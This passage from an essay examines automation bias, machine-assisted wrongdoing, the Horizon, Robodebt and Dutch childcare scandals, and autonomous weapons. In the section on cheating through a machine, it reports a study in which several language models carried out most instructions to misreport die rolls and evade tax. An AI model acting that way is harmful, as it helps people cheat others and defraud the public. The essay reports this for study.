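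Another experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps people reject the chatbot's wrong answers. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduced cognitive surrender. But the rewarded group also did much better when solving a puzzle without the chatbot.

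| | Solved without the chatbot | Solved when the chatbot was wrong | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 72% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 71% |

In both groups, wrong advice reduced the success rate by a little over a quarter. Rewards and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles but no better at sticking with a right answer when given bad advice. The comparison is rough because each person solved just one puzzle without the chatbot. The puzzles also had only a few cents at stake, so the results may not carry over to decisions about someone's liberty.

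### The same mistake from a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people would accept the same mistakes from a person as from an AI, which neither of the previous studies did. The participants were working teachers in Greece, 1,339 of them according to Silicon Canals. Each teacher reviewed a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, which supposedly came from either an AI or another teacher. In the example that Silicon Canals describes, the marks on the page show that four of five parts are correct, which should earn eight points, but the score is five, so a teacher could find the mistake by adding up the points.

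The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a score was too harsh, teachers' revised marks stayed 22 per cent further from a fair mark if the score had an AI label. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. General trust in machines doesn't explain this well, because it should have made teachers correct the lenient scores less too.

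The 22 per cent is a relative difference. If teachers who corrected a colleague's harsh score left the student one point short on average, those who corrected the AI's score would have left the student 1.22 points short. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* quotes Megalokonomou as saying the findings challenge the idea that human oversight is enough to prevent AI mistakes. The experiment supports her, but the teachers also left part of their colleagues' mistakes uncorrected, so human oversight isn't enough to prevent those either.

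Other experiments have found no preference for the machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, with 605 citizens, 904 citizens and 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, together with other information that cast doubt on it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the aircraft survey, the difference between the AI and the analyst was significant among all 9,000 adults but not in the smaller group of young people. These results suggest that a machine label slightly increases people's general readiness to accept advice, by an amount that depends on the task.

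### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it confirms a stereotype, which they call selective adherence. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to accept an unfavourable prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped group. The effect was similar whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

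Selective adherence can lead to unfair decisions even when the software is unbiased. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20 people in each of two groups for fraud. If officials accept 90 per cent of the wrong flags in one group and 50 per cent in the other, they will wrongly accuse 18 people in the first group and 10 in the second. An auditor who tested only the program would find that it treated both groups equally.

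However, the evidence that officials behave this way is weaker than the theory, because the civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have wanted to appear fair in a survey.

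### When judges overrule a risk score

Court records show how officials respond to machine advice outside experiments. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without a money payment, though judges could override it. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that racial disparities in bail grew after the change, partly because judges in counties with more white residents adopted the new default more readily. Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

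Some of those overrides may have rested on facts that the score left out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether bail judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they lacked outcomes for jailed defendants. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random choices.

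Random overrides do more harm than one might expect. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 800 defendants, of whom 10 per cent would fail to return to court, and jailing 200, of whom 40 per cent would fail to return if released. If a judge follows every recommendation, 80 defendants will fail to return. If she instead jails 50 of the first group and releases 50 of the second, chosen at random, the number in jail stays the same but she can expect 15 more failures. To do as well as the tool, she would have to release 50 people it recommended jailing who were, on average, no riskier than the 50 she jailed in their place.

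The other 10 per cent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while the less successful judges overreacted to striking events. A court that banned overrides would prevent many bad decisions but also lose some of its best ones. The average for all judges does not show this difference, and a judge who feels sure of her exceptions may belong to either group.

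Judges can also follow a recommendation without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions more likely, apart from any effect of the underlying prediction. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge's reputation, because she can point to the tool if a defendant she released attacks someone. A judge who follows bad advice for this reason is relying on the tool too much, but she may already know how often it is wrong, so showing her its error rate would not necessarily change her decisions.

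### Whether experts are less susceptible

Many of these experiments used students or online workers, who may care less about the answer than professionals would. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. They reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and report that nine found automation bias and four did not.

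| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers on tasks unrelated to their lives | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant training on tasks unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on tasks like their own work | 3, with weaker evidence | 4 |

The first column adds up to ten because the survey's lists are inconsistent, and its list of nine also includes one study twice. Even so, if the type of study made no difference, all four negative results would fall among the seven studies of experts on familiar tasks only about 3 or 4 times in 100. But Ziadeh and Knoche found this explanation by looking at the same studies, so the studies aren't an independent test of it. Some of the studies with negative results may also have been too small to detect the bias.

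The two kinds of study also differed in their tasks. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to make predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Such predictions are harder than checking a fact about the present, and people rely on advice more when a task is hard. A fair test would give experts and novices the same cases with the same advice.

Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that online workers follow wrong advice because they have no reason to make an effort. The evidence for this is mixed. A bonus made no difference in Beck's study. Shaw and Nave's rewards and feedback led people to override more wrong answers, but wrong advice still reduced their successes by about the same proportion. Knowledge probably matters more than motivation, because experts more often have a correct answer of their own to compare with the machine's. This fits the brain-scan study, in which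 wrong markings misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones.

Experience did not completely protect professionals, even on tasks close to their daily work. Wrong suggestions misled many of the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, and the AI label swayed Greek teachers, who grade work as part of their job. Expertise is also likely to help least on cases that experts find difficult, such as those the lung pathologists struggled with.

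## Delegation to machines and human wrongdoing

The Greek teachers who left an AI's harsh marks partly uncorrected had nothing to gain from them. Other people do profit when a machine does something wrong, and delegating the act to it can make it easier for them to behave badly. A landlord who would be ashamed to ring his competitors and fix rents with them can buy software that recommends rents to all of them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rent-setting program, advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that was used in unlawful price fixing.

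A landlord with such a program never has to state the dishonest instruction. He asks for more revenue, and the program finds a way to get it. He may feel less responsible for the result because he didn't choose the method, and he can tell an angry tenant that the system sets the price. These are forms of moral disengagement that people practised long before computers. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money through an agent tended to choose the agents who would give the least away. It also cites work by Cohn and others, who found that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person.

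### Cheating through a machine

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Each of 597 participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, whether or not the report was true. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a simple program to report for them. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll ("if it shows 2, report 2"). Others trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

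| How participants reported | Honest | Honest if they had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | not applicable |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% | almost 0% |
| Chose example reports | about 50% | 33% |
| Set a dial | about 15% | 14% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

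The last column, which is not from the study, complicates the most dramatic result. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it without thinking would have been honest about as often as the participants were. Moving it one position towards profit counted as partial cheating and gained about four cents. Some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise and not as a lie. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since participants in one group were careful enough to report 95 per cent honestly, and those in another were probably not careless either. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent among those who wrote rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, is clearer evidence because a rule such as "if it shows 2, report 6" has to be written deliberately.

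Köbis and colleagues asked participants in the experiments about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern. The idea that people feel less responsible when a machine cheats for them is therefore an inference from how participants behaved.

In another study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as requests to cheat, and they did not clearly request more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar experiment, participants had to declare their earnings and pay 35 per cent of them to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

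Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although obeying earned them more. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. Suppose that people delegate 1,000 die-roll tasks and, as in the study, ask for full cheating in about 150. Human agents would cheat in 60 of those even at the 40 per cent rate, while machines would cheat in more than 140. The people giving the orders are no worse when they delegate to machines, but more cheating occurs because machines refuse less often.

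Köbis and colleagues then tried three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, a more specific statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting it. Each went either in the standing instructions that a developer gives the model or at the end of the user's request. The flat prohibition at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings. In the die task, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept cheating unless the request ended with the flat prohibition. This is a practical problem because a company can easily add one general warning for all users but can't foresee every dishonest request and write a ban for it.

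All four models are now old, and their successors may refuse more or less often. The stakes were also tiny, since lying about every roll earned at most an extra 25 cents. A request to misreport a die roll could reasonably pass for a game, which may be why the models complied less often when the task was tax evasion. The tax evasion result is probably the better guide to behavior outside the laboratory, and the models usually complied in that task too.

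### Horizon and the Post Office

Nobody lost more than a few cents in these experiments, but in Britain a faulty accounting system helped to put people in prison. Between 1999 and early 2002, the Post Office introduced Horizon, made by a company that became part of Fujitsu, to keep the accounts of its branches, most of which belong to self-employed postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that software faults sometimes caused Horizon to show losses that had never happened. The Post Office made postmasters repay this money under their contracts, and between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

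*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, an appendix to Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment (2019), lists 29 entries with effects between 1999 and 2018. At least five of them did not affect branch accounts. The Callendar Square bug had effects from 2000 to 2010.

Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false figures. Williams also concludes that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew this or should have known it. A manager who knew was concealing a fault, whereas one who should have known but didn't may have trusted the computer too much, which is closer to automation bias. Williams has left the evidence on who knew to a later volume.

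Postmasters complained almost from the start, and for twenty years the Post Office insisted that the data were reliable. The law helped it, since courts in England and Wales have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the High Court that he had been able to insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first said this was impossible and later admitted that he was right. Even then, the Post Office's expert continued to reject Roll's account. The expert also counted a bug as affecting a branch's accounts only if nobody later corrected the loss, so he would not have counted a bug that left a postmaster £999.99 short for several months before it was corrected.

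According to Computer Weekly, Fraser said the Post Office had shown "a simple institutional obstinacy" and compared its position to maintaining that the Earth is flat. Some of its conduct may have been worse than obstinacy. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that an important Fujitsu witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Court of Appeal recorded in 2021 that Clarke also had to advise against destroying the minutes of meetings about Horizon. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but the people it had already convicted did not see his warning until 2020.

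Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people with the help of Horizon data, and that about 10,000 people are entitled to compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to the scandal. Williams calls this a real possibility but makes no definite finding, so the NZ Herald headline *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* is too strong. The article also recounts evidence that the Post Office tried to "hush up" one of these deaths by paying the widow £140,000 in instalments and having her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

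The court ruled for 555 claimants in December 2019, two decades after the first installations, and Parliament did not overturn most of the remaining convictions until 2024. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton, says that 9,100 people have received over £1.2 billion in compensation.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, unlike Horizon, did what its designers wanted, and the fault lay in the instructions. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. From 2015 the government divided each person's yearly figure evenly among 26 fortnights and demanded money back if this average was higher than the income they had reported. People then had to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years before.

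A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claims benefits. Averaging spreads her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits. If each dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system bills her A$6,500, though she reported everything correctly. This error affected casual workers and students, who often need benefits for part of a year, but not people with steady jobs.

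The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that such averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless said that no change in the law was necessary. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averages could not prove a debt, but the department did not appeal, so no higher court examined the scheme. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version.

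The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". It also heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving demands.

Automation let the government do this on a large scale. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, and contacted employers where the facts were unclear. By late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Nobody could have contacted employers at that rate, and the scheme's savings depended on skipping this step.

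### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than is often assumed. From 2013 the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a high-scoring file was not told why the model had picked it, and so could not judge whether the reason for suspicion was a good one.

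Most of the damage came afterwards, when people applied a rule requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit if they could not show that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs. Repayments could reach tens of thousands of euros. Officials also acted without the model in 2014, when they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the agency that arranged the childminders. They had no individual evidence against most of the parents.

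A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing rule for years and reversed its position only in October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated the families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021 and has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. A later parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), concluded that the same thing could happen again.

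### The fault and what people did about it

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Bugs showed losses that had not happened | Yearly income treated as if earned evenly | Foreign nationality treated as a sign of risk |
| Known warning from inside | 1999, before the launch | Late 2014, before the launch | March 2017, after families had lost money |
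| What people then did | Denied the fault and prosecuted | Left the warning out of the proposal | Shelved the memo |
| People harmed | About 1,000 convicted, about 10,000 entitled to compensation | About 433,000 | About 40,000 parents |
| Court ruling against the practice | December 2019 | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| From warning to ruling | 20 years | 5 years | 2½ years |

In two of the three cases, someone inside the organisation knew of the fault before the software harmed anyone. Better testing would not have prevented that harm, because the organisation already had, or could easily have got, the information that testing provides.

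In Britain and Australia, faulty software determined much of the failure rate in the expected-harm formula, but people determined how severe the failures were and how many went uncaught. A false shortfall of £2,000 does little harm if a helpline corrects it, but it is a catastrophe if a prosecutor calls it theft. People let failures go uncaught by dismissing the complaints that would have revealed them.

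Without the machines, these cases would still have been quite different. With paper accounts, the Post Office would have had to show where the money went, and could not have pointed to a system that courts presumed to be right. Dutch officials, however, could have ruined most of the same families with the all-or-nothing rule alone.

Officials also variously denied faults, concealed them or were indifferent to the harm, and these behaviours call for different remedies. Someone who denies a fault may sincerely believe the computer is right, and independent evidence might persuade them otherwise. Someone who conceals a fault already has the evidence, so only an outsider with access to the files can help. Indifference seems the hardest to correct. Many Dutch officials knew what the repayments did to families but regarded the law, rather than themselves, as responsible, much like the dutiful functionaries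 Bandura describes.

### Who takes the blame

The postmasters took the blame for a computer they could neither inspect nor repair. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

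In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while the computer drove, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that the company had committed no crime. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

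The investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's idea does not excuse operators who neglect their duty, but it does raise the question of who designed a job that consisted of watching for hours while almost nothing happened. Bainbridge had noted 35 years earlier that people cannot do this well.

Philosophers have worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot foresee what it will do in each case, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left them, and the operator cannot foresee it either. The machine itself cannot deserve blame, so if it does harm, responsibility seems to belong to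 no one.

People can be to blame for a harm without foreseeing the particular case. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, a company that puts a system in charge of benefit payments knows the system will sometimes be wrong, and it chooses whether to test the system, provide an appeal and listen to complaints. Designers, buyers and managers can answer for those choices regardless of how the system works inside, and they need to choose more carefully when the system is less predictable.

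This reply does not close the gap completely. If everybody took all reasonable care and the system still made a rare, deadly mistake, there may be nobody to blame, as with some accidents that involve no computer. The law can still make the company pay, because compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people will want to punish someone anyway, and may choose an innocent person. Punishing an innocent person would recreate the moral crumple zone.

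Courts have been reluctant to let organisations blame their software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a bereaved customer wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

In all three scandals, people escaped responsibility through a gap in enforcement rather than a philosophical gap in who could be held responsible. Horizon and Robodebt were not learning systems, and written warnings show who could have foreseen the harm. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that in late 2026 British police were focusing on 15 suspects, from more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They were still preparing files for prosecutors to decide on charges, and had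 said the files might not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028. Prosecutors now have to use an enormous number of documents to prove what each individual knew, whereas the Post Office had needed little more than a printout to prosecute sub-postmasters.

### When automation prevents wrongdoing

The features that made these scandals possible can also prevent wrongdoing. An official who decides who gets paid can demand a bribe or keep part of the money. A program that pays people directly gives him less opportunity to do either.

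The best evidence comes from *Building State Capacity* (2016), a study by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar of fingerprint-linked payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The government introduced the cards first in randomly chosen districts, in an area with 19 million people. In the state's job programme for the rural poor, the share of money that disappeared before reaching workers fell by about 41 per cent, and workers received their wages faster. Nobody lost access as a result, partly because officials could still pay people who had no card.

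*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the same three economists, reports a much worse result in the state of Jharkhand, where the government made fingerprint checks compulsory for people collecting subsidised food. The checks did not reduce corruption on their own, and people who had not linked their identity number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less food. When the state later used the new records to cut shopkeepers' deliveries, less food went missing, but households also received less. Letting officials make exceptions gave them a chance to steal, but it also allowed them to feed people whose fingerprints the machine could not read.

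Delegation can also hold people to their better intentions. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors*, groups had to contribute enough money to a common fund to avoid a collective loss. They succeeded more often when each person chose an artificial agent beforehand to play for them, probably because they could no longer hold back money out of greed or annoyance with the others. This is compatible with the findings of Köbis and colleagues, because people who decide in advance will still commit to cheating if it pays. Cheating paid in the die task, whereas a selfish machine in the common fund game could bring losses on its owner too.

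Good behaviour by machines may also have side effects. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which moral AI changes the actions open to people and what they gain from them. Over time, this can change how common moral preferences are in a population, even if no individual becomes less moral. The warning is theoretical, and the paper does not test or repeat the Köbis experiments.

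Computers leave records, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. How useful this evidence is depends on what the record contains. A rule to report every die roll of 2 as a 6 shows an intent to cheat, but a dial set to "maximize profit" looks like an ordinary business decision.

Someone independent must also be able to read the records. Fujitsu kept logs of Horizon's faults and of its engineers' attempts to deal with them. In the High Court case, the postmasters' expert, Jason Coyne, and his team examined about 7,500 of these documents, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert did. Fraser relied on that work. Logs from the early 2000s described faults that the Post Office denied in court throughout those years, but the postmasters on trial had no access to the logs.

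## Misconduct and machine error in the use of lethal force

Killing is irreversible, unlike the postmasters' convictions, which Parliament could overturn. Human misconduct is also a stronger reason to hand decisions to machines in war than anywhere else, because soldiers decide whom to shoot while they are frightened, exhausted and sometimes grieving for friends. A machine won't kill out of revenge, but it can still classify a school as a naval base, and people who trust it may then attack the school.

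### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a figure move in a doorway may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait until the figure shoots first, since the army would lose only a machine. It also would not act out of anger or revenge. Arkin adds that it could record what the soldiers beside it do and report their crimes.

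Much of his evidence about people comes from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |
| Had damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 9% | 12% |
| Agreed that all civilians deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
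| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |

On an anonymous questionnaire, troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to admit mistreating civilians as troops with low levels. The true rates may be higher, since some troops may not have admitted it. The answers cover hitting civilians and damaging property, but don't show how often troops unlawfully killed anyone, which is the rate an armed robot would have to improve on. The link with anger is only a correlation, since heavy fighting can both make soldiers angry and bring them into contact with more civilians they might hurt.

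Ethics training may be a cheaper remedy for misconduct than robots. Warner and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, reported on an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders taught ethics with clips from war films. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent after it. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers may have admitted less after the training because they knew which answers their superiors wanted.

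Arkin would put the restraint into software, which he calls an ethical governor. Before the robot fires, the governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, or if no order requires the attack. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least damage to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that damage is too great for the target's military value. In one of his test cases, based on a group of Taliban fighters whom an American drone filmed at a funeral in 2006, the governor blocks the attack because the fighters are standing in a cemetery.

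Every step depends on a correct description of the target. A governor with a rule against attacking schools would not protect a school that its database lists as a naval base.

How much this matters depends on why soldiers kill civilians. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, 20 out of anger or revenge and 80 because they mistake them for fighters. Robots would not kill the first 20, but if they made a quarter more mistakes than soldiers, they would also kill 100 civilians. Nobody knows the real proportions. Arkin accepts that robots are not yet good enough and has called for a moratorium on their use until they are.

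His comparison also leaves out wrongdoing by the people who give the orders. Some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, but the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested carried out dishonest instructions more often than people did. A government that wanted a massacre could also omit the governor.

### Discrimination, dignity and accountability

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, doubts that a robot could tell whom it may shoot. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he points out that the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could use. The law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and protects them unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera can't show whether a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb or clearing a drain.

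Soldiers also make mistakes in telling fighters from civilians, so the difficulty doesn't prove that robots would do worse. Image recognition has improved a lot since Sharkey wrote, but mainly at recognising objects. His objection is therefore weak for a weapon that hunts submarines but strong for one that patrols a town where the fighters wear ordinary clothes.

The philosopher Peter Asaro would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) compares killing in war to a death sentence. We would not let a program condemn people, however accurate it was, because the accused is entitled to have a person consider the case. Asaro thinks anyone an army means to kill is entitled to the same. A person can also decline to kill when killing is legal. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding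 up his trousers, though the rules of engagement would have allowed it.

But if robots killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, following Asaro's principle would lead to five more deaths, and those five people might not think it had protected their dignity. Much ordinary killing in war also fails his test. An artillery crew firing at a map reference, for example, does not consider the case of any individual it might kill. Amanda Sharkey, who also worries about these weapons, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that critics should not rely on dignity alone, partly because people mean such different things by it.

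In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow objects that autonomous weapons would open the same responsibility gap that Matthias described. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for unlawful killings. He compares robots to child soldiers, whom adults cannot fully control and who are too young to bear full responsibility.

A general who sends an unpredictable machine into a town can be held responsible for that choice, just as a company can be for the software it puts in charge of benefits. Keeping people in control does not guarantee accountability. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its commanders mistook an aid worker in Kabul for a terrorist and killed him and nine other civilians. People made every decision, but the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Armies seldom punish honest mistakes, so autonomous weapons would widen an existing gap in accountability.

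### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In two older cases, military crews made opposite errors with automated systems. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

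Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. One of them had read a military code, probably because he had left his equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up another aircraft. Fogarty concluded that another crew member then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Someone suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

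Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's report does not describe Aegis making that identification. Aegis supplied the correct altitude, speed and code, and people misread them or relayed them incorrectly. The large displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Fogarty recommended looking at ways to add this. Since the crew had no clear identification to reject, stress and a poor display explain more than distrust of the machine does.

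Arkin cites the Vincennes in favour of robots because machines lack the human tendency to interpret new evidence as confirming a fear. He is probably right about that ship, but in the 2003 Iraq war the software itself misidentified aircraft. American Patriot missile-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft.

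The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew got no reply when they checked for one. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. They also had a poor picture of the wider airspace because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. They fired because they believed that a missile was coming at them.

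The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. In a month of fighting, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software had misclassified only one mission in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms. If crews had fired at every missile it reported, almost a third of their targets would have been friendly. The batteries actually engaged 11 targets, two of which were friendly.

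An order to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made no difference to the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did trust the machine. The cases do support Arkin on another point, since both crews that fired thought they were about to die. An unmanned battery could have waited, provided it was not protecting people nearby.

### The strike on the school in Minab

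On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so almost everything known about the decision comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. In September, officials who took part in the inquiry described it to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they said.

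That account gives a death toll of more than 150, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites other counts from Iranian state media, which reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International, which reported 156 people killed, 120 of them children.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Straight Arrow News, satellite images show a single compound in 2013 and a fence between the school and the base by 2016. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American records still listed the site as a military facility.

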